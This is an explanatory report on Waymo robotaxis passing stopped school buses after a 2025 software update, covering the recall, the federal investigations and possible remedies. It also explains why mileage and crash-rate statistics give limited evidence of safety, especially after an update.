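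### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car with no safety operator on board came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and along its other side, near children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the federal investigation in October, cites a media report as its source for the incident.

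Waymo explained the defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form a company uses to notify the regulator of a recall. Its cars are designed not to obstruct "priority vehicles", which include school buses. While waiting for a bus, a car could calculate that it was in the way and drive on to clear the road. The feature was not new, but cars began doing this only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicted what others would do. The change to prediction had brought the rule to stay stopped into conflict with the rule to keep out of the way.

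On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring recorded a car that slowed to 8 km/h for a bus and then drove on. This may not be the Atlanta event, because the car in Atlanta stopped. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and identified the cause. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed software that prioritises staying stopped over keeping out of the way. It filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect and reported no collisions.

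The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations by late November. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five of them came after Waymo's letter of 5 November about the update. These five are weak evidence against the update, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November. By late January, the count had risen to 23, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), and the district confirmed that violations had continued after the recall.

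At least one later violation happened differently. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a car in Austin that stopped correctly for a bus on 12 January. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hit.

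Both federal inquiries remain unresolved. The NTSB has yet to determine a probable cause for the Austin incidents, which could take until about early 2027, based on the 12 to 14 months that CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported in January. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

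The fix may still have had an effect. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the update was complete, so a lower rate could produce more incidents over a longer period. To compare the rates, investigators need the number of times Waymo cars met stopped buses, which NHTSA requested in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

Waymo responded that it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and not every violation leads to a citation.

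### What might have kept the cars stationary

The most promising remedy for the original defect is a rule on the car's planned movement that forbids it from passing a stopped school bus while the bus's red lights are flashing or its stop arm is out. A separate checker could have enforced this rule regardless of what the planner concluded about being in the way. The grounding problem is smaller here than with pedestrians, because the cars had already responded to the bus.

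The January incident shows a limit of this approach, because the rule applies only if the system has determined that the signals are active, and the car had requested confirmation from a human assistant. A stricter rule would keep the car stationary until its sensors indicated that the signals were off or a second assistant confirmed this. Some cars would then wait unnecessarily and might block traffic.

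Before the car moved off, a consistency monitor could have checked whether the reason for stopping still applied. In January, it might also have compared the assistant's answer with the camera images. How well this would work depends on how reliably the car recognises the signals, which the public documents do not show.

An independent braking channel would not have helped, because the lane beside a stopped bus can be clear, and a lidar layer then has nothing to brake for until a child steps into it. Waymo stresses that its collision avoidance kept working throughout. Collision avoidance reduces the risk, but the law requires drivers to wait because a child may appear too late for anyone to stop.

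The requirements did not specify which of the two rules took priority. Developers could have tested this by simulating a stopped school bus before each release. The recall report does not say whether Waymo ran such a test on the August version.

Restricting the operational design domain is a quicker remedy. Waymo did this in two other recalls in 2026 while it worked on new software. According to NHTSA, it restricted motorway driving after cars risked entering closed construction zones, and tightened its weather limits because cars could drive into floodwater. The Austin district asked Waymo for a similar restriction, to keep its cars off the road when school buses were picking up and dropping off students. The district told CBS News that Waymo had refused.

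### How many miles without a death

Developers often cite distance driven as evidence of safety. A formal version of this in ISO 26262 is the proven-in-use argument, which uses a product's service record to infer that it is safe. The argument holds only if the product has stayed essentially the same and its future conditions of use resemble the past ones.

Suppose fatal accidents happen independently at a constant rate of r deaths per mile, with one death in each. The probability of driving n miles without a death is then

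P = e^(−rn)

To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below r, developers need enough miles that a fleet with rate r would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of avoiding a death. Setting P to 0.05 gives

n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3.0 / r

The American rate in 2013 was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so n is about 275 million miles. NHTSA reported in October 2025 that Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week. At that pace, 275 million miles would take more than two and a half years. A single death would raise n to about 435 million miles.

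Uber's test fleet drove too few miles on its Tempe route before the crash to show that its death rate was as low as that of human drivers. The fleet had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or roughly 560,000 miles. Even without a death, that distance would support only a claim that the rate was below 535 deaths per 100 million miles, nearly 500 times the human rate.

The calculation also assumes that future miles resemble past ones, so a fleet's old record does not automatically apply when it starts driving in snow, on motorways or in a new city.

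### Comparing crash rates

Injuries are more common than deaths, so developers can compare injury rates after fewer miles. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told The Robot Report that its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. An assessor would need to know the mileage and the number of crashes behind this ratio. The table uses invented counts and treats the human rate as exactly known:

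| Crashes expected from human drivers | Crashes by the automated fleet | Ratio | 95% confidence interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 2 to 470 |
| 60 | 5 | 12 | 5 to 37 |
| 600 | 50 | 12 | 9 to 16 |

All three fleets look safer than human drivers, but only the last result is precise. The comparison must also be with human drivers on similar roads, since robotaxis operate in selected areas.

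Comparisons with human drivers also depend on what kind of driver is assumed. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 27 km/h to under 10 km/h before hitting her, and estimated from a model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 23 km/h. This comparison assumes that both drivers were travelling at the same speed before braking. A careful driver might have approached more slowly because children and a crossing guard were nearby. NHTSA is examining how Waymo's cars are meant to behave near schools.

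Peña also said that Waymo performed better than human drivers around school buses, and noted that Austin had recorded more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers. Comparing a total for all of a city's drivers with a count for one fleet is of little use unless both are divided by the number of encounters with stopped buses.

### Why a software update weakens the evidence

Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles by July 2025. The August release then introduced the school bus defect when its new prediction method created a conflict. Those miles could not have revealed the defect because they were driven with earlier software.

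There is much less evidence if only miles driven with the current version count. The August software was in wide use for about seven weeks before its replacement began to arrive. At two million miles a week, that is about 14 million miles. Even without a death, that distance would support only the claim that the rate is below about 21 deaths per 100 million miles, which is roughly 20 times the human rate.

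Most updates leave much of the system unchanged, so discarding all the earlier miles would be too strict. But developers who want to keep them must show that the change cannot affect the behaviour in question. This is difficult for a retrained network, whose internal structure can change throughout. The school bus defect suggests that it can also be difficult for the software around the network, because a change in how the system predicted other road users altered its response to a stop signal.

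Any systematic fault in a software update also reaches every car that installs it, whereas human drivers make many of their mistakes independently. A confidence interval that treats incidents as independent can therefore be too narrow.

Developers can recover some evidence by testing each new version on recorded drives and simulated scenes before release. Such tests would have caught the August defect only if they included a stopped school bus and ran long enough for the car to decide that it was in the way.
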